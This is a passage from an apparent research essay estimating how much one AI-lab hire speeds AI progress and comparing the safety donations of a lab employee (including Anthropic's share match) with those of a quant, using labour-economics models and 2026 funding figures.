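*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these findings inconclusive. That judgement carries some weight because Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors. The two versions differ on whether researchers need more compute for experiments as training runs get larger, and the paper says this is still unclear.

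### Half an hour a year

The disagreement about *σ* hardly affects the estimate for a single hire. A lab that spends its research budget well will get as much research from its last dollar of pay as from its last dollar of compute, because otherwise it could get more research by moving money from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in such a lab, the percentage increase in research from 1% more labour equals labour's share of the budget. If 30% of the budget goes on researchers, 1% more researchers will produce 0.3% more research.

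*σ* determines how that share changes with the mix of people and compute, and adding one person to thousands barely changes the mix. Even if *σ* were only 0.01, her effect would be less than 1% smaller than this rule implies. But if *σ* were exactly zero, she would add nothing unless the lab also bought the compute she needs.

One hire therefore raises research effort by labour's share of research costs divided by the number of researchers. With a share of 0.3 and 5,000 researchers in the field, that is 0.3/5,000, or 0.006%. If progress is proportional to research effort, the hire adds 0.006% of a year's 8,760 hours, or about half an hour of progress, each year.

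The share of 0.3 is close to Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, but it would be much too low for ordinary science. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) used data on 151 computer-vision models to estimate that research using deep learning would be about five times as capital-intensive as American science and engineering research, where equipment typically takes 3 to 20% of spending. One more scientist therefore makes less difference in AI than in a field of the same size where most of the money is spent on people.

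Neither the number of researchers nor their share of costs in 2026 is public, but the estimate needs only that share divided by headcount. Since the share is total pay divided by the research budget, the result is one researcher's pay divided by the budget. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), Anthropic spent that amount in the first half of the year, or about $18 billion at an annual rate, though some of it paid for serving customers. If Anthropic's research budget, including pay, is $15 billion a year and the whole field's is four times as large, a recruit who costs $1 million a year adds 0.0017% to the field's research effort, or about nine minutes of progress a year.

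In this version, a lab that pays someone $3 million a year presumably expects about three times as much from her, or 26 minutes. The true effect could be larger than her pay suggests, because a large employer that hires more people may have to raise pay for those it already has. Lehr's estimate for companies with large research staffs implies that the full cost of one more inventor is about two-thirds above that inventor's pay, which would raise the nine minutes to fifteen. The effect could also be smaller, because labs also pay for work that only helps them catch up with rivals and adds little to the field.

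### Corrections to the half hour

Two other corrections make the figure smaller. First, better algorithms are only one source of progress, because labs also train their models with more compute each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. With half an hour of extra progress in algorithms, AI would therefore reach a given level of capability about a quarter of an hour sooner.

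The second correction is for the field's growth. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort roughly triples each year, in line with growth in staff and chips. Over the next twelve months the physicist does work that would take today's field half an hour, but by the end of the year the field would need only ten minutes to do it. With both corrections, a milestone a year away arrives about five minutes sooner because of her work.

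### Exceptional recruits and large groups

A researcher who is ten times as productive as average adds about five hours a year before these corrections. To add a week, she would have to be worth about 320 average researchers, which some people may be. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, because such models imply that some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

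Such people could raise the average effect of recruiting even if they are rare. If one recruit in a thousand is worth 300 ordinary ones and the rest are ordinary, the average recruit is worth 1.3 ordinary researchers. A lab can't tell in advance which physicist will have Kaplan's influence, so the average is the right figure for someone deciding whether to join, unless she has good evidence about how much influence she would have.

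Large groups have effects measured in days. The following figures use the formula and leave out the two corrections.

| Researchers added | Labour's share of costs | Researchers already in the field | Progress added in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, average | 0.3 | 5,000 | 32 minutes |
| One, average | 0.15 | 9,000 | 9 minutes |
| One, ten times as productive | 0.3 | 5,000 | 5 hours |
| 150, average | 0.3 | 5,000 | 3 days |
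| 500, average | 0.3 | 5,000 | 8 to 11 days |

The 150 in the table is roughly the number of people who joined Anthropic or OpenAI from finance within a year. Three days is too high an estimate for that group, because not all of them were researchers or additions to the field.

The value of *σ* starts to matter at 500 hires, where the lower figure assumes it is 0.1 and the higher one assumes it is 2.58. It matters much more if the number of researchers doubles while compute stays the same. Research effort then rises by 27% if *σ* is 2.58 but by only 4% if it is 0.1, and at 0.1 even an unlimited number of researchers could add no more than about 4%. Estimating what would happen if labs drew thousands of people from finance therefore requires knowing *σ*, but deciding about one job offer does not.

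### A six-week delay, for comparison

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks helps check the size of these figures. Lifland reports that, in the forecasting model built by his group, the AI Futures Project, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

The delay does so little because Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms with the models they already have, and the next model will benefit from those improvements when its training starts. At half an hour per researcher, 90 to 140 average researchers add two to three days in a year. By this rough comparison, a year's recruiting from finance could cancel out most or all of the delay's effect, but only if nearly all of the recruits were researchers who would not otherwise have worked in AI.

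Rules about how labs use their models have larger effects. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping up such a wait while AI takes over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock used the same group's model and estimated that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. If an average researcher speeds AI up by half an hour a year, it would take more than 600 of them to speed it up by two weeks in a year.

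### Whether new staff bring new chips

A new researcher can run her experiments on chips that her colleagues would have used, or her lab can buy more. In her first year she will mostly share her colleagues' chips, because labs order compute long before they use it and won't change those orders for one hire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more.

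Over several years, hiring and buying chips are harder to separate. Anthropic's compute commitments come to about $160 million for each of its roughly 5,000 employees, but that average is a poor guide to what one more employee adds, because much of the compute will serve customers or train large models, and neither use depends on whether a team has nine members or ten. Current spending on compute and infrastructure is a better guide. It is about $3.6 million a year per employee, so even if a new researcher needed the average amount, she would increase the total by only 0.02%.

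The effect on demand for compute also depends on whether the lab is short of money or chips. If its budget is fixed, paying a researcher a million dollars leaves a million less for compute, so hiring her reduces its demand. Anthropic doesn't seem to be in this position, since according to Mowshowitz it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. A lab with that much cash can pay for both. But if chipmakers are already producing all they can, any extra chips it buys would otherwise have gone to another buyer, until new factories open.

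The effect of easier recruiting on demand for compute also depends on the disputed value of *σ*. Suppose a large new supply of quants lets labs hire researchers more cheaply. With a fixed research budget and a *σ* of 2.58, labs would spend more of the budget on people and less on chips. With a *σ* close to zero, they would hire only slightly more people and spend the savings on chips for them. If cheaper research also leads labs to do much more of it, they may buy more chips in either case.

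So the two parts of the worry about recruiting, that it speeds up research and that it raises demand for chips, are in tension. If people can easily replace compute, hiring hundreds of them adds a lot of research but does little to raise demand for chips and may reduce it. If people and compute are complements, hiring adds less research unless the lab also buys more chips. Amodei's remark to Patel about causing GPUs to exist fits the second case better.

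### The chips at trading firms

A physicist who turned down the lab might have used many chips at a trading firm anyway. McMurray compared trading firms' descriptions of their own equipment in October 2026. XTX Markets claims more than 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024. Jane Street has its own GPUs and reportedly has two cloud computing contracts worth a combined $19 billion. Hudson River Trading has built a data centre inside a Norwegian mountain. Citadel Securities rents specialised AI chips from Google, which it described as four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper.

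At trading firms, too, buying chips seems to lead to hiring more than hiring leads to buying chips. McMurray writes that a firm with more GPUs will usually hire more machine-learning staff to use them. Jane Street now has separate internships for machine-learning research and machine-learning engineering.

When a quant moves from one of these firms to a lab, total demand for chips therefore rises only by the difference between what she would use in the two jobs. That difference could be small, or even negative if she leaves a team that trains large trading models for one that writes software. The purpose of the computing does change, since chips used to find patterns in share prices contribute nothing to a frontier model.

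Trading firms' competition for chips slows the labs very little, since Jane Street's two contracts are worth about 2% as much as Anthropic's commitments. Even if trading firms lost so many quants that they cancelled orders, the labs would gain few chips.

### When AI does part of the research

The calculation so far counts AI systems only as part of the compute bill, but by 2026 they were also doing some of the researchers' work. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems for its own staff had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its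 rivals if it fails to do this.

Tadepalli models how this could change the value of a human researcher. In the model, AI can do some research tasks and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so doing some very well doesn't make up for neglecting others. Tadepalli sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61, within a range from 0 to 0.83.

AI's progress then has two opposite effects on the value of a hire. As AI gets more efficient at the tasks it can already do, the human tasks become the bottleneck, which makes people more valuable. But people become less valuable as AI learns to do new tasks, because fewer are left for them. The figures below, calculated from Tadepalli's formula, show how much research output rises with 1% more human researchers.

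| Amount of AI labour | AI can do half of the tasks | AI can do 90% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times human labour | 0.81% | 0.11% |
| 100 times human labour | 0.95% | 0.34% |

If AI can do almost every task, people and AI become interchangeable. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, 1% more people would add about 0.01% to total labour. In a field of 5,000 researchers, one more would add about a minute of progress a year.

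Tadepalli's estimates suggest that the loss of human tasks is the faster of the two trends. The evaluator METR measures how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete half of the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At that rate, AI would take over 92% of the remaining human work within a year. Even with the lowest value Tadepalli considers for how strongly longer tasks translate into automated work, it would take over 63%.

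These figures assume that research work resembles METR's tasks, which people can complete in a known time and check afterwards. They also leave out compute for experiments. If compute is the real limit, more labour of either kind adds less than the table implies.

The kind of work a quant does therefore matters more than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently, and least with work that takes many, such as designing a new type of model. Speeding up code, one of the skills labs want from quants, takes few resources to check. AI may also compete with physicists at choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026. Complex debugging was still difficult for AI systems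 that spring.

Better AI also speeds up the research that produces the next AI, so a small human contribution could have larger effects later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop would sustain itself if research became 15% more productive with each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point over the previous 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, but that the loop is getting stronger. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability.

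But even in a runaway loop, one hire would speed up progress only slightly. If the physicist raised all research effort, human and AI, by 0.006% from now on, the loop would go through the same steps 0.006% faster, and an explosion of progress due in a year would arrive half an hour early. In practice, her percentage contribution would shrink over time, because AI labour would grow much faster than hers.

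## Whether a lab job or a finance job brings more money to safety work

The physicist with two offers could fund safety research from either job, donating mostly cash if she joined the trading firm and mostly shares if she joined the lab.

### Giving from finance

Nobody seems to have published a total for quants' donations to safety work. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main funders, includes one with a clear link to finance, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, founded it in 2023. The fund gave away about $15 million in 2025 and is expected to give about $40 million in 2026. This is weak evidence about quants, because the fund pools money from several donors and BlackRock is an asset manager, not a trading firm. The list also leaves out traders who give privately or through larger funds.

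The best-known attempt to fund safety work from trading ended in fraud. Sam Bankman-Fried, a former Jane Street trader, founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and became one of the main donors to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. When FTX collapsed in 2022, charities lost grants that its Future Fund had promised, and some had to return money they had already received. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

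An ordinary quant gives from lawful pay, so her gifts carry no such risk. FTX is more useful as a warning against charities depending on one fortune. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the head of the charity Wild Animal Initiative thinks effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on a single funder. However, many of them now expect a great deal of money from Anthropic shares.

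### What Anthropic has set aside

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes what the company, its staff and its founders have promised to charity. They have promised shares, not cash, so the value of the promises changes daily with the share price. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day of trading and closed at $87.64 on its third.

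| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When charities could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match on those shares | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Up to a year after the listing, if they go ahead |

The two staff figures rescale an estimate that TechCrunch made when the shares stood at about $95.

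The Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic owns, holds 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The fund could pay for a lot of safety work or for none. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

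About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company matches donated shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer employees. One employee said the older terms cover up to half of a person's shares, and the newer terms up to a quarter. If TechCrunch's figures are right, the company adds an average of about 2.3 shares for each one pledged, which implies that around 65% of the pledged stock belongs to people on the older terms. A quant who joined in 2025 or later would be on the newer terms.

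Other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg reports in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company recorded the match as an expense in the figures it showed investors. For anyone who wants more money to go to charity, this is an advantage, because most of those investors would probably not have given the money away themselves.

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the company describes the pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Staff pledges look firmer. One employee has described a legally binding commitment to give away half of their shares.

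Very little of this money depends on whether the physicist joins. The fund holds 5% of the company either way, and the founders made their pledges long before her offer. She can add to the total only through her own gifts and by making the company more valuable. Anthropic says the commitments total roughly 20% of its shares, so each $1 million she adds to its value, beyond what the runner-up would have added, makes them worth about $200,000 more. But an employee who makes a frontier lab more valuable has probably also helped it develop AI faster.

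### A lab employee and a quant compared

Suppose a newer Anthropic employee has a grant of shares worth $4 million. She pledges 25%, or $1 million, and the match doubles that to $2 million. A quant who earns $800,000 a year and gives away 30% of it, or $240,000, would need eight years and four months to give $2 million.

The grant takes four years to vest, so it is fairer to compare the two over four years. The employee's gifts come to $500,000 a year, including the match, and the quant's to $240,000. Without the match, the employee would give $250,000 a year, so the match accounts for nearly all of the lab's advantage in this example.

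The number of years the quant needs is proportional to the share price and to the fraction of the employee's gift that goes to safety work. The table assumes that the quant gives only to safety work.

| Share price | All of the employee's gift goes to safety | Half does | A fifth does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Stays the same | 8.3 years | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |
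| Doubles | 16.7 years | 8.3 years | 3.3 years |

Over four years the quant gives $960,000, which is 48% of the employee's $2 million gift. If her grant was worth $4 million at $83 a share, the two would give equal amounts at a share price of about $40. If the price stayed at $83, she would match the quant's giving to safety work by sending 48% of her gift there.

The second comparison matters less to the physicist than to someone comparing typical lab staff with a quant who chose finance to fund safety work. The physicist has the same convictions whichever offer she takes, so if she would give half of her donations to safety work while at the lab, she would probably give about half while at the trading firm. In that case the fraction cancels out and the lab keeps its lead.

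The assumption that the quant gives 30% is generous. One participant in an online discussion recalled a survey in which the median person who claimed to be earning to give donated about 5% of their income. At that rate, the quant would give $40,000 a year and need 50 years to give $2 million. Not all lab staff give generously either. If half of the newer employees pledge the full 25% and the rest pledge nothing, the average gift is $1 million, including the match.

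Someone who would give away 30% of her pay as a quant might also give some of her salary at the lab. Giving 30% of a $300,000 cash salary would add $90,000 a year to the shares she donates.

But a quant's pay can rise quickly. If it grew by 15% a year and she kept giving 30%, her donations would reach a total of $2 million during the sixth year. Even at constant pay she would give $4.8 million over twenty years, and a lab employee would need further equity grants to match that. A long career in finance could therefore bring in more, if money given in the 2040s is still useful.

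Under the older terms, an employee with the same $4 million in shares could pledge half of them, and the match would turn that $2 million into $8 million. The quant would need 33 years to give that much. People who joined early enough to get those terms also usually have far more than $4 million. Their gifts explain why the total is so large, but the offer made to a quant today is much less unusual.

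Anthropic's listing removed another advantage of the lab job. Before it, almost the only people who could profit from the company's growth were its employees and investors. A quant who expects that growth to continue can now buy Anthropic shares with her bonus and donate them. She can also choose not to buy them, and her donations would then hold up better if AI shares crashed. A lab employee can't easily diversify until her shares vest and she can sell them.

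### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

At OpenAI, most of the charitable money belongs to a foundation rather than the staff. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) put the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in the company at about $220 billion in May. A physicist who joined OpenAI would have no more say over that money than one who went into trading. She could donate her own shares, but OpenAI would presumably add less than Anthropic would, or nothing, since Ransohoff describes Anthropic's donation match as the most aggressive that any technology company has offered its employees.

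The foundation has been slow to fund safety work. It gave nothing in 2025, by Manifund's count, and will probably give about $250 million in 2026. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber threats as well as model safety, but by November it had not published a list of them.

Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so DeepMind staff can sell their shares soon after they vest. This suits donors who want to give early. There seem to be no public figures for how much DeepMind staff donate.

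A small piece of evidence suggests that Anthropic's staff are unusually interested in this kind of giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 of them had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But three of them were recruiters, who may have registered to find staff rather than charities.

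### From pledge to safety work

A pledge can take years to reach a working charity. Many employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose the recipients later. American law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Fortune (2026) reports that these accounts hold more than $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year. If the employee's account did not grow and paid out a quarter of its balance each year, charities would have received $500,000 of her $2 million after one year and about $1.5 million after five.

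Adam Nash, whose company provides such accounts to Anthropic's staff, expects them to give faster than earlier donors because they already see what AI is doing. However, his company benefits when they open accounts. Ransohoff estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion to give. The Next Web traces the widely quoted figure of almost $40 billion a year to the assumption that they will give away 10% annually. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* points out that the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5% a year during earlier waves of American philanthropy. At that rate, they would give about $4 billion to $6 billion a year.

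Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic's donors have old ties to effective altruism, which has long funded malaria prevention and animal welfare as well as AI safety. An employee who gives through GiveWell will mostly pay for goods such as bed nets and medicines in poor countries. The US Treasury Secretary says one of the founders plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. The first grants from a $50 million commitment that Anthropic made separately from the fund went to a food bank, a winter shelter and similar groups near its offices.

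One person who studies AI safety funding guessed that the founders would spend 17% of their wealth on good safety work. The same person guessed that the staff had pledged 65% of their wealth and would spend 14% of their wealth on good safety work, about a fifth of the amount pledged. The guess about pledges looks much too high, and the guesses about safety work may be no better. Pledges of 65% would be worth more than $230 billion at the listing price, while TechCrunch's estimate comes to about $66 billion even with the match.

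If a fifth of that $66 billion went to safety work, it would be about $13 billion. A thousand quants who each gave $240,000 a year would need 55 years to match it. No such group of quants is known to exist. Finance would need thousands of committed donors, or a few extremely rich ones, to become a comparable source of money. But most of the $13 billion would come from people who joined Anthropic years ago, so it doesn't show how much a new recruit will add.

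### How much money safety work can use

Funding for safety work has roughly tripled in a year, judging by Manifund's figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
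| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total counts some money twice, because funders give to one another, and it includes Coefficient's $1 billion budget for all catastrophic risks. Even so, a $2 million gift would be only about 0.1% of that total, and a quant's yearly $240,000 about 0.01%.

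Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most of the growth in safety funding so far has come from funders like this rather than from newly rich lab staff. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* found that all the large funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Gifts of Anthropic shares would mostly add to the amounts in the table.

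Whether organisations could spend so much more is disputed. The person who guessed how much the founders and staff would give estimated that $7 billion today, invested well, would fund every good safety nonprofit until superintelligence arrives, while more than $100 billion would eventually be available. If so, most of the money would have to go to something else. The same person suggested buying compute so that AI systems could do safety research outside the labs, which they thought could use tens of billions of dollars. The $7 billion estimate depends on investments doubling every year while spending grows by 60%, and it would be much higher if returns were lower.

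Recent grants suggest that safety work has room for more money now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where outside experts advise donors on applications, expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round and now expects about $45 million. Coefficient has made a single $160 million grant, and its call for people to start new safety organisations offers more than $200 million to those that grow large enough. These figures show that funders found more projects they liked than they had planned for, but the additional projects may not have been as good as the first ones.

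Funders may run short of staff before they run short of projects. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific work, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Manifund estimates that Coefficient has the equivalent of 75 people working on AI safety grants, or about one for every $13 million. The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, or one for every $83 million. A donor with $2 million who studies a few small organisations might find something the large funders have missed, but a busy researcher or trader may not have time to do this.

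### Giving before the money arrives

If a lot of new money is coming, a dollar given before it arrives may do more good than one given afterwards. Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, made this argument about Anthropic's listing in December 2025, as Transformer recounts. Suppose a charity expects $1 million this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would increase its budget by 10% this year but by only 1% next year. Early money can also pay for managers and office space, which the charity needs before it can use the $10 million well.

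A finance job has the advantage in the short run, because a quant can give away part of her pay before the end of December 2026. Most of Anthropic's staff face a lockup, a period after a listing when they may not sell or give away most of their shares. It lasts up to 180 days, though it could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. For the founders it can last a year.

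The physicist, however, has not yet earned anything at either place. By the time she has money to give, the first large donations from Anthropic's staff will probably have arrived, so her gift will be a smaller share of the total whichever job she takes. The argument for giving early applies mainly to people who already have savings.

A short timeline also makes a long career in finance less useful. The quant in the example needs eight years to give as much as the lab employee, and Christiano thinks the critical period may be over within one year. If only the next twelve months count, the quant can give $240,000 in cash, while the employee will have at most a quarter of her grant. That quarter is worth $500,000 with the match, but it helps only if the shares vest, the lockup ends and the money leaves the donor-advised fund in time.

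### Money that some organisations refuse

Some of the organisations that check the labs' work refuse money from them. The evaluator METR told Transformer that it accepts nothing from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it is usually stricter in practice. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from the major AI companies or any of their employees. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and publishes Transformer, has a similar rule.

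If the physicist worked as a quant, all three could take her money. The lab's match therefore adds nothing for the organisations whose independence matters most, and a donor who wants to fund outside checks on the labs is better off in finance. The rules vary a lot, though. Epoch AI accepts money from large labs, and the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have published no policy on gifts from lab staff.

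The problem is more pressing because Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review the companies' safety claims and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. A reviewer that gets a third of its budget from Anthropic's staff would lose income if the share price fell after a damning report, even though it owns no shares itself.

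Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, warned that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. But he would be enthusiastic about AI staff using their money to improve their own industry, because they know it better than any other cause.

Large funders have tried to reduce such conflicts. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. Coefficient also invests in some AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in firms its policy grants might affect. This protects Coefficient's independence without making it refuse money, but an employee can't donate shares that haven't vested.

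Donors can also change how charities behave. *Incoming money, integrity and collective action problems*, a post on the EA Forum, warns that every organisation may start pitching directly to Anthropic's staff, and that some may be dishonest to raise more. Researchers might stop telling funders frankly about their failures. Quants could attract the same attention if they became known as donors, but they are spread over many firms and few people know which of them give.

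### Critics without funding

Safety charities can miss out on money because they refuse it or because donors choose not to fund them. The publication Transformer expects little of Anthropic's wealth to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models, or MIRI, whose researchers want a ban on superintelligence. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused even Coefficient of refusing to fund PauseAI "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The money is most likely to go to organisations that test models, study alignment or design rules that companies can accept.

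One critic expects most of lab employees' donations to pay for inoffensive research of the kind the labs already do. The donors need not be cynical for this to happen, because people who work at a frontier lab tend to be more hopeful than its critics that AI can become safe without a pause, and so see less reason to fund a campaign for one. Someone else pointed out that Anthropic's leaders have said they want the world to be able to slow down. Wanting that option is different, though, from paying people to demand that the labs use it now.

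Anthropic funds some political work that could restrain it. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. By March, Anthropic employees had given about $400,000 to four politicians who support AI regulation. Company policy and staff donations may therefore favor regulation more than the critics expect, though such regulation falls far short of a pause.

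The match doesn't apply to donations to political candidates, because it covers gifts to registered charities, which may not support candidates under American law. In the example, the employee's $1 million would remain $1 million if she gave it to campaigns, and the quant would give as much in a little over four years.

Critics have other backers. Jaan Tallinn, who provided $34 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, wants to fund speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI. One more donor outside the labs would still help critics more than it would help alignment researchers, who already have several large funders. A quant who wanted AI to slow down could give to PauseAI without opposing her own employer.

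### What the labs' pay does to nonprofits

AI labs give their staff money to donate, but they also compete for the people those donations could fund. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has lost staff to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its head, Stella Biderman, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that their pay tripled or quadrupled when they moved (*How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*).

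In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, argues that philanthropy should pay for safeguards on AI because governments move too slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. But philanthropy can do this only if nonprofits can hire people who understand frontier models, and the labs pay those people the most.

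The supply-and-demand model gives a rough estimate of the cost. In a field of 10,000 researchers, with the lower elasticity of labour supply used earlier, one more post at a lab raises pay by about 0.0067%. If safety organisations spend $1 billion a year on people who could work at a lab, and have to raise their pay by the same percentage, the extra post costs them about $67,000 a year. That is 13% of the $500,000 a year that the employee and the match give in the example. The true cost is probably lower, because many people accept less money to work on safety and not all of the $1 billion would go to people the labs want.

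The cost disappears if the lab hires someone who would never otherwise have considered AI, because pay then stays the same. Recruiting from finance therefore harms nonprofits less than recruiting from the existing field, and much less than hiring away the nonprofits' own staff.

Donations can also raise pay. If funding for safety organisations grows much faster than the number of qualified researchers, the organisations will bid against one another and against the labs to hire them. With a supply elasticity of 0.5, $2 million would buy only about $670,000 worth of additional work, and the rest would go into higher pay. With an elasticity of 3, it would buy $1.5 million worth. This applies equally to money earned at a lab and in finance, and it makes donations less valuable compared with a capable person choosing to do safety work herself.

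## How the effects are weighed against each other

To compare her two offers, the physicist has to set the good she might do at the lab against the harm, and then subtract what she would have achieved as a trader:

net effect = *a*(*W* + *G* − *H*) − *T*

*W* is the value of the safety work she does at the lab, or later with skills she learned there. *G* is the value of her gifts to safety work, including the employer's match. *H* is the harm she does by speeding up AI. The additional share, *a*, is the fraction of these three effects that would not have happened without her. *T* is what she would have given to safety work, or done for it, as a trader. If the result is above zero, the lab job does more good than the trading job.

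The additional share comes from the job market. In the supply-and-demand model it is *d*/(*d* + *s*), which was two-thirds in one earlier example and a quarter in the other. The share doesn't multiply *T*, because her replacement at a trading firm would probably give very little.

The terms also need a common unit, such as a dollar given to safety work in 2026. The harm from speeding up AI is the hardest to convert. One way is to assume that when AI arrives an hour sooner, the world loses an hour of the work that safety funders pay for. They expect to give about $1.85 billion this year, or $210,000 an hour. Before corrections, the estimate is that a capability researcher adds half an hour of progress a year, which would be $105,000 of harm. An hour is probably worth more than $210,000, because governments and the labs' own safety teams also use the time, and some experiments can't be sped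 up with more money.

The expression leaves out any harm she would do as a trader. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* cites a rough estimate that people in finance cost the American economy about 30% of their salaries, which would be $240,000 a year for a quant who earns $800,000. But the article also values a dollar given to the Against Malaria Foundation as highly as $80 given to random Americans. If safety work is as good a use of money as malaria nets, about $3,000 of her donations a year would offset the harm.

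### Replaceability shrinks the gifts too

80,000 Hours wrote in 2015 that the gifts of a donor who gives away at least 30% of her income are "not at all replaceable". Few of her colleagues would give that much. But about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme, so the runner-up for the physicist's job might well have given shares away too.

Someone who discounts the harm of her work because another person would have done it therefore can't count her own gifts in full. The newer Anthropic employee from the earlier example pledges the matched maximum, so she and the company together give $500,000 a year. As a quant, she would have given $240,000. Suppose all of this money goes to safety work and the additional share is two-thirds. The lab job then comes out $190,000 a year ahead if she discounts only the harm, but only $23,000 ahead if she also discounts the gifts.

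The second figure assumes that anyone she displaces would have given as much as she does. If half of the newer employees pledge the maximum and the rest pledge nothing, the average replacement's donations, including the match, would come to $250,000. She displaces a third of a replacement on average, which costs charities about $83,000, so she adds $417,000 and the lab job comes out ahead by $107,000. A recruit who gives more than her colleagues can claim more of the credit, but only for the amount by which her giving exceeds theirs.

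### Three cases

The table uses an additional share of two-thirds and the simpler assumption that a replacement would behave like the recruit. All figures are for one year. The safety researcher's work is worth $400,000 if a nonprofit would have to spend that much for the same research. The table also assumes she speeds up AI a fifth as much as a capability researcher does.

| Recruit | Safety work | Gifts | Harm | Gifts if in finance | Net effect |
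|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability researcher who gives nothing | $0 | $0 | $105,000 | $0 | −$70,000 |
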